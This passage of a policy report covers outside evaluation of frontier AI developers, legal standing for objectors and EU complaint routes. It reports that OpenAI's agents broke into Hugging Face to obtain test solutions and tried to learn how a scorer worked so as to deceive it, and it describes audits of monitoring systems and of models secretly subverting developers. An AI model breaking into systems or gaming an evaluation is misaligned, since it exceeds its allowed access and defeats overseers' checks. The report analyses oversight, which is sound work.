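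Someone outside the company also has to read the result. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of its product and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could see the report. Raji and colleagues propose that auditors register every report in a database, with at least a summary available to the public or to vetted readers. They also describe a compromise from accounting, where the American board that oversees financial auditors agrees not to publish certain defects in an audit firm's work if the firm corrects them within 12 months.

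In all six third-party schemes where the company picks its own auditor, the auditor needs accreditation from an official or professional body. AI developers also pick their evaluators, but those evaluators don't need accreditation. Some evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard under which they should disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. This helps readers judge a report, but an evaluator who writes a bad one has no licence that can be revoked.

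### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

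Working with the regulator, the economists randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, they made several changes together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool of money, so a factory could not reward or punish them.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements (back-checks).
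- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit, where a false reading would keep the client out of trouble and still look plausible.

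Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The second result matters more to an objector because it shows that honest reports can change what a company does as well as what outsiders know about it.

### What carries over to AI

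The finding about incentives probably applies to AI evaluation too. It isn't specific to chimneys, and Raji and colleagues cite similar results for credit ratings, supply chains and accounts. A public body could collect a levy from frontier developers, use it to pay evaluators, and decide which evaluator examines which company. Back-checks are also feasible, because a second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model.

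But central payment would solve less of the problem in AI, because evaluators often depend on developers for access more than for money. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that the access and free computing power it gets from them encourage it to stay on good terms with them. To copy Gujarat's system, a regulator would also have to decide which evaluators get access, so that a developer couldn't turn away one whose last report it disliked.

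Random assignment also works best when there are many auditors and many companies. NPR reports one estimate that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI. Many of their staff have worked at developers or have friends there, so an evaluator chosen at random might still have a conflict of interest.

Gujarat's auditors also had the advantage of using established instruments to measure known pollutants against a legal limit. No agreed instrument measures whether a model would deceive its developer, and no law sets a limit on such deception. Two honest evaluators could disagree, so a bonus for matching the back-check might reward them for choosing the same familiar method.

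The factories probably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. A developer may not face comparable consequences for a bad report. The trial is therefore good evidence for changing how evaluators get their work, but much weaker evidence that better evaluations alone would make developers more careful.

### The July breach and the monitoring pilot

Outside evaluators worked more closely with developers in 2026 than before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents, according to a progress report by METR (2026). Both were planned exercises, but the Hugging Face breach in July gave outsiders a chance to investigate a real incident.

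Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. In their first report, the researchers raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they noted gaps, and OpenAI gave them fuller records during a third visit on 15 and 16 August. By then they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

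The extra visits prevented at least one mistake. The researchers had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, meant a stage in a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the others' work.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Trying to deceive an examiner is a different safety problem from copying answers, so the outside investigation pointed to a problem that OpenAI's early account had missed.

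OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine and the seven questions they could answer. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans for preventing another breach. The researchers could not query the internal model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down. They had so many transcripts to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Greenblatt described as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones.

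METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It also let the researchers quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals noted in the report.

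In a footnote, METR added that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators after future incidents had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR stands by the findings. The footnote shows that the prospect of losing future access can influence how evaluators write, even when the company is cooperative and nobody makes a threat, though it doesn't prove that dependence changed a finding.

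At about the same time, METR and Redwood ran a pilot of embedded evaluation at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

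METR and Redwood found several flaws in the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

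The risk of helping attackers justified keeping the full report private, but it doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't say where OpenAI had made redactions. The pilot probably made OpenAI's systems safer, but outsiders learned little from it about whether those systems were safe enough.

### Pledges in September

In September 2026, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

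For its first embedded evaluator, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Enron's auditor similarly had other business with Enron. The conflict may not affect Faculty's work, but NPR found that neither company's press release had mentioned it.

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits the companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices. Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters points out that the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a developer could meet it with a much weaker arrangement than the one Altman had promised.

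Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter that month: independent control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The letter gave evaluators a common position to bargain from, which they needed because a developer can usually replace one evaluator with another.

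A single evaluator can have little power to negotiate for testing time. OpenAI agreed to give the nonprofit SecureBio five business days to test the Astra model for dangerous biological abilities before its release, but gave it four. Under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortage of time, but OpenAI released the model without waiting for a fuller test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

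### The dispute over editorial control

Negotiations over the September promises soon became difficult. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

Both companies objected to this description. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

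OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with some of its earlier terms. Its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the evaluators in the summer pilot couldn't independently disclose redactions. OpenAI may have changed its practice since then, which would be an improvement, but an evaluator would still be wise to get the new practice in writing.

The developers' main concern is that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. These precautions are reasonable, but both have drawbacks. Staff may speak less freely with a minder in the room. If the second rule applied to whole organisations, it would also prevent comparisons across companies, such as METR's in early 2026.

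Evaluators can take some precautions themselves. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a few of its staff may know. This reduces the risk of a leak, but it can't determine whether a published report should include a detail, such as a model's architecture, that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Under current arrangements, the developer usually decides.

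### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

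UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to know in advance what to ask or whom to ask.

Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic decides who moves up, so evaluators in the lowest tier who want more access have a reason to be agreeable.

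Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, while large banks get whole teams of examiners. The two arrangements also differ legally, since a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

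METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report within weeks of the announcement, according to METR's list of publications. The review on misalignment came out on 20 October and the review on automated research on 5 November. It is too early to know how Anthropic would respond if METR reported that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four organisations have different tasks and very different terms.

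Apollo has a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, which Apollo can check against training data and records.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion, which it can check by running its own tests on the models.
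- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which requires records of what they did.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable, which requires access to the monitoring systems.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. The rule for conversations with OpenAI staff is stricter, according to Apollo's statement, quoted by Zvi. Apollo can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

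This rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee can be mistaken or may repeat gossip. But it also lets OpenAI keep out an accurate statement that nobody can document. Apollo's right to report a refusal is a useful protection, and readers should check whether the published reports mention any refusals.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. After the Hugging Face breach, METR had urged developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, but its first assessment doesn't include a general review of incidents.

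Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models OpenAI hasn't released. The two plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027. Goodfire will study the models' internal computations during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

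| Arrangement in 2026 | Staff and time | Access | Payment | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach investigation at OpenAI | Three people, six days on site | Agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts | No fee, but about $400,000 in computing credits | OpenAI could redact; METR could say whether anything important was missing |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | METR takes no fees | A broad summary, without independent disclosure of redactions |
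| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, except for architecture and some other data | METR takes no fees | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, records and approved staff | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | About six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and approved staff | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Nothing about internal-only models |

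Critics quickly objected that the program fell short of Altman's promise. Von Arx said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, added that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams. Zvi pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also called the program a retreat.

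OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list and can request formal statements about things they have learned informally.

The critics are right about the promise. Employees don't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. The rule on contacts is also the most damaging restriction for outsiders, because an employee with a serious concern would have to accept that OpenAI will learn of the conversation. The program is still more useful than a test through an interface, because Apollo may be able to establish whether training encouraged deception, which no customer could find out.

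### Audit duties in state law

A developer can scale back or end all these arrangements, so several states have considered making outside review mandatory or at least more reliable. The European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers use third-party evaluators, according to NPR. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of large frontier developers, but California's SB 53 does not.

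Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify developers. Developers would have an incentive to seek certification because it would help them defend themselves if someone sued over harm caused by their models. That protection could also make it harder for an objector to win a later lawsuit. A certifier that depends on developers for business could be tempted to pass them too easily, as a car emissions station might with its customers, so the scheme would need a state authority willing to withdraw approval from lenient certifiers.

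California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. An objector could then have found out who an auditor was and complained about a bad audit, though enrolment doesn't prove competence.

A law that requires audits prevents a developer from refusing them altogether. But if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has the same incentives that produced false readings in Gujarat. A stronger law would have a public body assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team check a sample of their work.

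## Who may complain or sue

An outside evaluator's finding that a developer has broken its own safety rules changes little until someone brings it to a body that has to respond. In the United States that body is usually a court, and most people who object to frontier AI would have trouble getting a judge to hear their case. In the European Union anyone can complain to a regulator, but the regulator has few obligations to most complainants.

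### The three tests in an American court

Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only real "cases" and "controversies". A plaintiff therefore has to prove standing before a judge will consider whether the defendant did anything wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) sets out three tests:

1. Injury: the plaintiff has suffered a real harm that affects them in particular, or is about to.
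2. Causation: the defendant probably caused the harm.
3. Remedy: a court order would probably put it right.

An organisation can sue on behalf of its members if it identifies at least one who could have sued alone. When opponents of a port project in the Gulf named nobody who fished, boated or worked near the site, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to consider their arguments. It wrote that concern without injury does not give opponents standing, the legal right to bring a case.

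Judges defend these tests as a limit on their own power. They say someone who merely dislikes a policy should try to persuade legislators, who answer to voters. The Supreme Court gives the example of a factory in Maine that illegally pollutes a neighbour's land. The neighbour can sue, but a woman in Hawaii can't, even if Congress has passed a law authorizing her to.

A catastrophe caused by AI might harm both women. The Supreme Court accepted in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that sharing a harm with millions of others doesn't rule out a lawsuit, provided the harm is concrete. But before a catastrophe, each woman faces only a risk. Nothing distinguishes her from anyone else who worries about AI, and she can't show that the harm is about to happen. If she waits until it happens, a court order will be of little use.

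### A pesticide and half a million members

Courts sometimes accept a risk as an injury. The most encouraging precedent for objectors is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to government rules. An international treaty had banned most production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed exemptions for critical uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the EPA had allowed too much.

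NRDC's expert estimated that the exemptions would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts. The court initially dismissed the case in March 2006. According to ELR's summary of that ruling, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the judges thought the claim that NRDC's members would face more cancer was too speculative. They had considered each member's yearly risk, which was tiny.

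In August the same judges changed their minds because the EPA's own expert had told them it made more sense to measure the risk over a lifetime. By the EPA's figures, the exemptions gave each person a 1 in 129,000 chance of non-fatal skin cancer. The pesticide industry put it at 1 in 200,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the court inferred that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule. That was enough for standing, even though nobody could say which members they would be.

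NRDC still lost, because the court ruled that the international decisions it relied on were not law that a federal judge could enforce. The D.C. Circuit also declined to say how small a risk could be and still count, and it has since been cautious. When Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, claimed that a weak tyre safety standard put its members in greater danger on the road, the D.C. Circuit (2007) asked for more evidence. It dismissed the case the following year.

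### The Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 two residents of Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together. They feared it would destroy the Earth. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii recorded three theories of how this might happen. The collisions could start a reaction that turned the planet into a lump of "strange" matter, create a tiny black hole that swallowed it, or produce a magnetic particle that set off another runaway reaction.

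The European research centre CERN owned and ran the collider. Sancho and Wagner sued CERN too, but never properly served it. That left the American agencies, which had contributed $531 million, less than 10 per cent of the construction cost. The plaintiffs argued that the agencies should have studied the environmental effects first. The agencies submitted a CERN safety review that found no basis for concern, and the district court dismissed the case.

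The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) upheld the dismissal because Wagner failed all three tests. He had shown at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear does not count as an injury. The American agencies did not control the collider, so their failure to write a report could not have caused the disaster he feared. An order against them would not have stopped CERN. The high-energy collisions had already begun when the court ruled in August.

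Wagner failed in the Ninth Circuit because he had no credible evidence that the Earth would be destroyed and had ended up in court against the wrong defendant. The court didn't say that such a harm was too widely shared to count as an injury. NRDC had an estimate built on a model that both sides used, and it was suing the agency that had issued the permits. An AI objector should therefore worry more about evidence and the choice of defendant than about the size of the feared disaster.

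### How the Supreme Court treats future harm

Two later U.S. Supreme Court cases help show where an AI suit would fall between these examples. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and others challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners abroad. They spoke to people the government was likely to be watching, so they expected it to intercept their conversations.

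The court counted five things that would have to happen first. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, choose to use this particular law, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and catch a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. The court called this chain too speculative, because a future injury must be "certainly impending". It conceded in a footnote that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough, and courts have since accepted either wording.

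Some of the plaintiffs claimed standing because they had spent money to protect their conversations, but the court said people can't create standing by harming themselves over a hypothetical danger. The court also rejected a suggestion that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was listening, because the plaintiffs had to prove their own case. An outsider who suspects that a developer is using a dangerous model internally would have the same difficulty, because the proof is inside the company.

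In *TransUnion*, a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. It had sent false reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the court let those people claim damages. Nobody outside the agency had seen the false entries about the other 6,332, and the court held that a risk of future harm alone did not entitle them to damages.

But the U.S. Supreme Court added that such a risk can support a request for an order to prevent the harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". This favours someone who wants to stop a training run, since they are asking for an order rather than money. The ruling also limits what Congress can do for them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Lessons for a Federal Private Right of Action in US Privacy Law* warns legislators that the court will now give less weight to their view of what counts as a harm.

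Climate change is the closest current comparison, because almost everyone shares that risk too. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by young people against President Trump's orders to increase fossil fuel production. The judges found the injuries too speculative to trace to the orders, and the remedy beyond a court's powers, according to Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026). The science of climate change is far more settled than any forecast about AI.

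### An imaginary suit over a training run

Suppose the university scientist who objected to a training run at the start of this report joins a civil group with 500,000 members. The group asks a federal court to halt the run. Its experts estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that the finished model will kill everyone.

On paper this injury looks much larger than NRDC's. Each member's risk is about 13 times the EPA's figure for skin cancer, and death is worse than a treatable cancer. The expected number of deaths among the members is 50.

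But the two risks are distributed differently. If the skin cancers occur independently, the chance that at least one of NRDC's members will get one is between 92 and 98 per cent. In the AI case, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that no member is harmed and a 0.01 per cent chance that all of them are. A judge who asks whether some member will probably be injured would therefore answer yes for NRDC and no for the AI group. This ranking of the two dangers seems wrong, but it follows from a test designed for individual injuries.

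The developer would also dispute the estimate by breaking it into a chain like the one in *Clapper*: the run succeeds, the model acquires a dangerous ability, the company's tests miss it, the safeguards fail, and someone or something uses the ability to kill. If each of the five steps has a 16 per cent chance, the chance of all five is about 1 in 10,000. There is no accepted method for estimating those percentages, and the developer could find qualified experts who would put each of them much lower.

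Causation would be easier to show than it was for Wagner, because the group is suing the company that controls the training run. It would be harder to show if the disaster depended on a terrorist misusing the model, because courts following *Clapper* are reluctant to rely on guesses about what independent people will do. The developer could also argue that a rival would soon build a similar model, so its own model would make no difference to the risk.

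The same argument would arise over the remedy. A judge can order an American developer to stop, which no American judge could do to CERN. But the group would have to show that stopping one company reduces the danger even if its competitors continue. *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) offers some help, because the Supreme Court accepted that a rule on car emissions could be worthwhile even though it would only slow climate change. However, the plaintiff was a state losing coastline, and the court said that states deserve special consideration.

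Even a plaintiff with standing needs a law that the defendant has broken. California's SB 53 leaves enforcement to the state Attorney General. The tort of public nuisance covers harms to the whole community, but a private person who relies on it normally has to show a different kind of injury from everyone else's. An outside group's suit would most likely fail for lack of injury, and even if it didn't, the group might have no law to invoke.

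A narrower suit by Hugging Face over the July 2026 breach could do better, since the company could easily show an injury. To get an order governing OpenAI's future conduct, it would have to show that another break-in was likely. Such an order might require OpenAI to contain its agents, but it probably would not stop OpenAI from training its next model.

State courts are another possibility, because Article III doesn't bind them. The law firm BCLP's *TransUnion v. Ramirez* notes that the Supreme Court's ruling in that case may push claims without a concrete injury into state courts. Some states have more generous rules on standing than the federal courts, but the plaintiff would still need a state law that the developer had broken.

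### Authors, attorneys general and rivals

The people who have got furthest in court against AI developers had an ordinary legal interest to defend, and authors are the clearest example. Copyright is a kind of property, so a writer whose book a company has copied doesn't need to prove any danger from AI.

In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books to build a library for training its models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was lawful fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A class action followed, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books.

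The settlement made collecting pirated books, a careless way to get data, very expensive. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it could keep its models and train new ones on books it had bought. Copyright gave the authors standing to sue and considerable leverage, but only over their own works.

In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case by programmers who said OpenAI and Microsoft had taken their code. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers lost because their pleadings hadn't given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue a theory about material fed into AI systems.

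State attorneys general have a different kind of standing. A charity holds its assets for a public purpose, and the law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting that purpose because the public can't easily sue to do so. OpenAI's parent was a charity registered in Delaware and based in California. When it wanted to restructure its business so that investors could hold ordinary shares, it needed both states' attorneys general not to object.

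They announced their terms in October 2025. The non-profit would keep its power over the company's board. On safety and security, the directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The non-profit's safety committee could require safeguards, including a halt to a model's release. Its chair would not sit on the company's board but could attend board meetings. The Delaware Attorney General would get advance notice of major changes in governance.

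These conditions concern safety much more directly than the Anthropic settlement does. The attorneys general could get these conditions because OpenAI wanted something from them, and the same opportunity won't arise at a developer that was never a charity. Dozens of California non-profits and several former OpenAI employees had urged the attorneys general to act, but they had no right to a reply and can't enforce the conditions now.

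Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to use charity law himself. He sued in February 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a business and enriched themselves. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted more than $130 billion paid to the non-profit, Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman removed, and the restructuring reversed.

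On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that California allows three years for a claim about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury decided that Musk had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he complained of. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

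Musk was right that nobody had ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary on Mondaq, points out that the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late. As a donor, Musk still got much further than a member of the public could have, and the trial made private emails, texts and Brockman's diaries public. But OpenAI completed its restructuring seven months before the verdict, and it could argue persuasively that he was a competitor trying to sabotage it.

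Rivals can also sue under competition law, because lost business is a concrete injury. Musk's companies claim that Apple and OpenAI conspired to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026, and a Texas jury will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Further competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft remain in the California case, although Mondaq reports that the judge has expressed doubts about them because competition in AI is fierce. Winning such a case would help a rival sell its own models, but may do nothing to slow development.

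### Complaints in the European Union

The EU's AI Act offers three routes that don't depend on the American idea of injury.

| Route | Who can use it | What they can raise | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 85 | Any person or organisation | A suspected breach of the act | A national market surveillance authority takes the complaint into account |
| Article 89 | Downstream providers, meaning businesses that build AI systems on a model | A suspected breach by the model's developer | The complaint goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission |
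| Article 90 | A scientific panel of independent experts | A concrete risk at EU level, or a model that meets the criteria for "systemic risk" | The Commission may use its powers to investigate |

Article 85 is the most open route. Bloomington's council, the scientist and the foreign ministry could all use it, and none of them would have to prove that a breach had harmed them. But complaints go to a market surveillance authority, which mainly supervises finished products, while the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The authority can ask the Commission to act on a complaint about a frontier model. The complainant can't make either body investigate, and has no right under Article 85 to a decision on the substance.

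Article 89 lets firms that build AI systems on a developer's model complain directly to the AI Office, the office responsible. For example, if a developer doesn't supply the technical information that the act requires, a firm that builds hospital software on its model can send the office a reasoned complaint with the facts and the rule it thinks the developer has broken. However, the firm may hesitate to accuse a company on which its own product depends. A university scientist who has found a more serious breach can't use Article 89 unless she also sells an AI system.

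The panel's alerts come closest to an objection to a model itself, because the panel doesn't need to show that the developer has broken a rule. Its members must be independent of AI developers, which gives them some protection, but the Commission chooses them and may decide not to act on an alert. If it does act, it can eventually restrict a model or take it off the market.

Neither Article 89 nor Article 90 appears to have led to any public action against a frontier developer so far. This is weak evidence of failure, because the Commission could only start enforcing these rules in August 2026 and doesn't have to announce each complaint or alert. Outsiders can't tell whether the routes work unless the Commission publishes at least how many complaints it receives and what it does with them.

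All three serve an ordinary objector with evidence about an unreleased model badly. She can write to a national authority that doesn't supervise the model, or try to interest a member of the panel. The AI Act also allows approved consumer organisations to bring collective suits over breaches that harm consumers. These suits may eventually be stronger than any complaint, because a court has to answer them, but it isn't clear that a model harms consumers before they can buy it.

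### Giving public interest groups the regulator's powers

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a much stronger right in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under what they call tripartism, a public interest group becomes a third party alongside the regulator and the company. It gets three things:

- All the information that the regulator has.
- A seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
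- The same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute the company.

In California, tripartism would let a civil group read the confidential summaries of internal risk that developers send to the state. The group would also take part in any discussions between the Attorney General and a developer about how to correct a fault. If the Attorney General accepted a weak promise, the group could itself sue the developer. Of the five conditions for a credible objection, tripartism would provide information, standing and some leverage. The group would still have to find its own experts and protect itself from retaliation.

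Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to solve a problem in the relationship between regulators and companies. They start from a game devised by the political scientist John Scholz. A company can comply with the spirit of the rules or evade them, while a regulator can cooperate, by overlooking small lapses and helping to fix problems, or punish every violation it finds. The following scores are invented, with the company's first and the regulator's second:

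| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Company evades | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If they meet only once, the company does better by evading, whatever the regulator does, and the regulator does better by punishing. They end up with 2 points each, though both would get 3 if they cooperated. If they expect to keep meeting, each can reward cooperation and retaliate against betrayal. A company that evades gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. With these scores, cooperation is worth keeping up if the chance of another round is at least a half.

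Regulation works better when officials have long relationships with companies and some discretion. But these also make capture easier, because a company that deals with the same officials for years has time to offer them favours. Suppose a developer can save $10 million by skipping a safety test, and the official in charge would overlook this in return for a future job that costs the developer $2 million. Both of them gain and the public bears the risk, but to outsiders the arrangement looks just like sensible flexibility.

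A public interest group with the same files can tell the difference, so the developer has to worry about the group too. If the group had an even chance of winning a $20 million penalty in court, the expected cost would be $10 million, which wipes out the saving before the developer pays for the job. The developer could try to buy off the group as well, but that would cost more and add another party who might talk. The official also has less reason to accept a favour if somebody else may expose it.

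Ayres and Braithwaite want the group to step in when leniency does harm, and otherwise let cooperation continue. The group shouldn't punish every lapse, because some rules are pointless and an official who ignores them helps the public. The choice of group is important because deciding when to step in takes judgement.

In the United States, Congress also can't simply give a group the same right to sue in federal court as a regulator, because under *TransUnion* the group has to show a concrete injury. The False Claims Act gets around this by letting a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money. The plaintiff relies on the government's injury rather than their own. A similar law for AI might work, but a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that these suits were unconstitutional, and the question is not settled.

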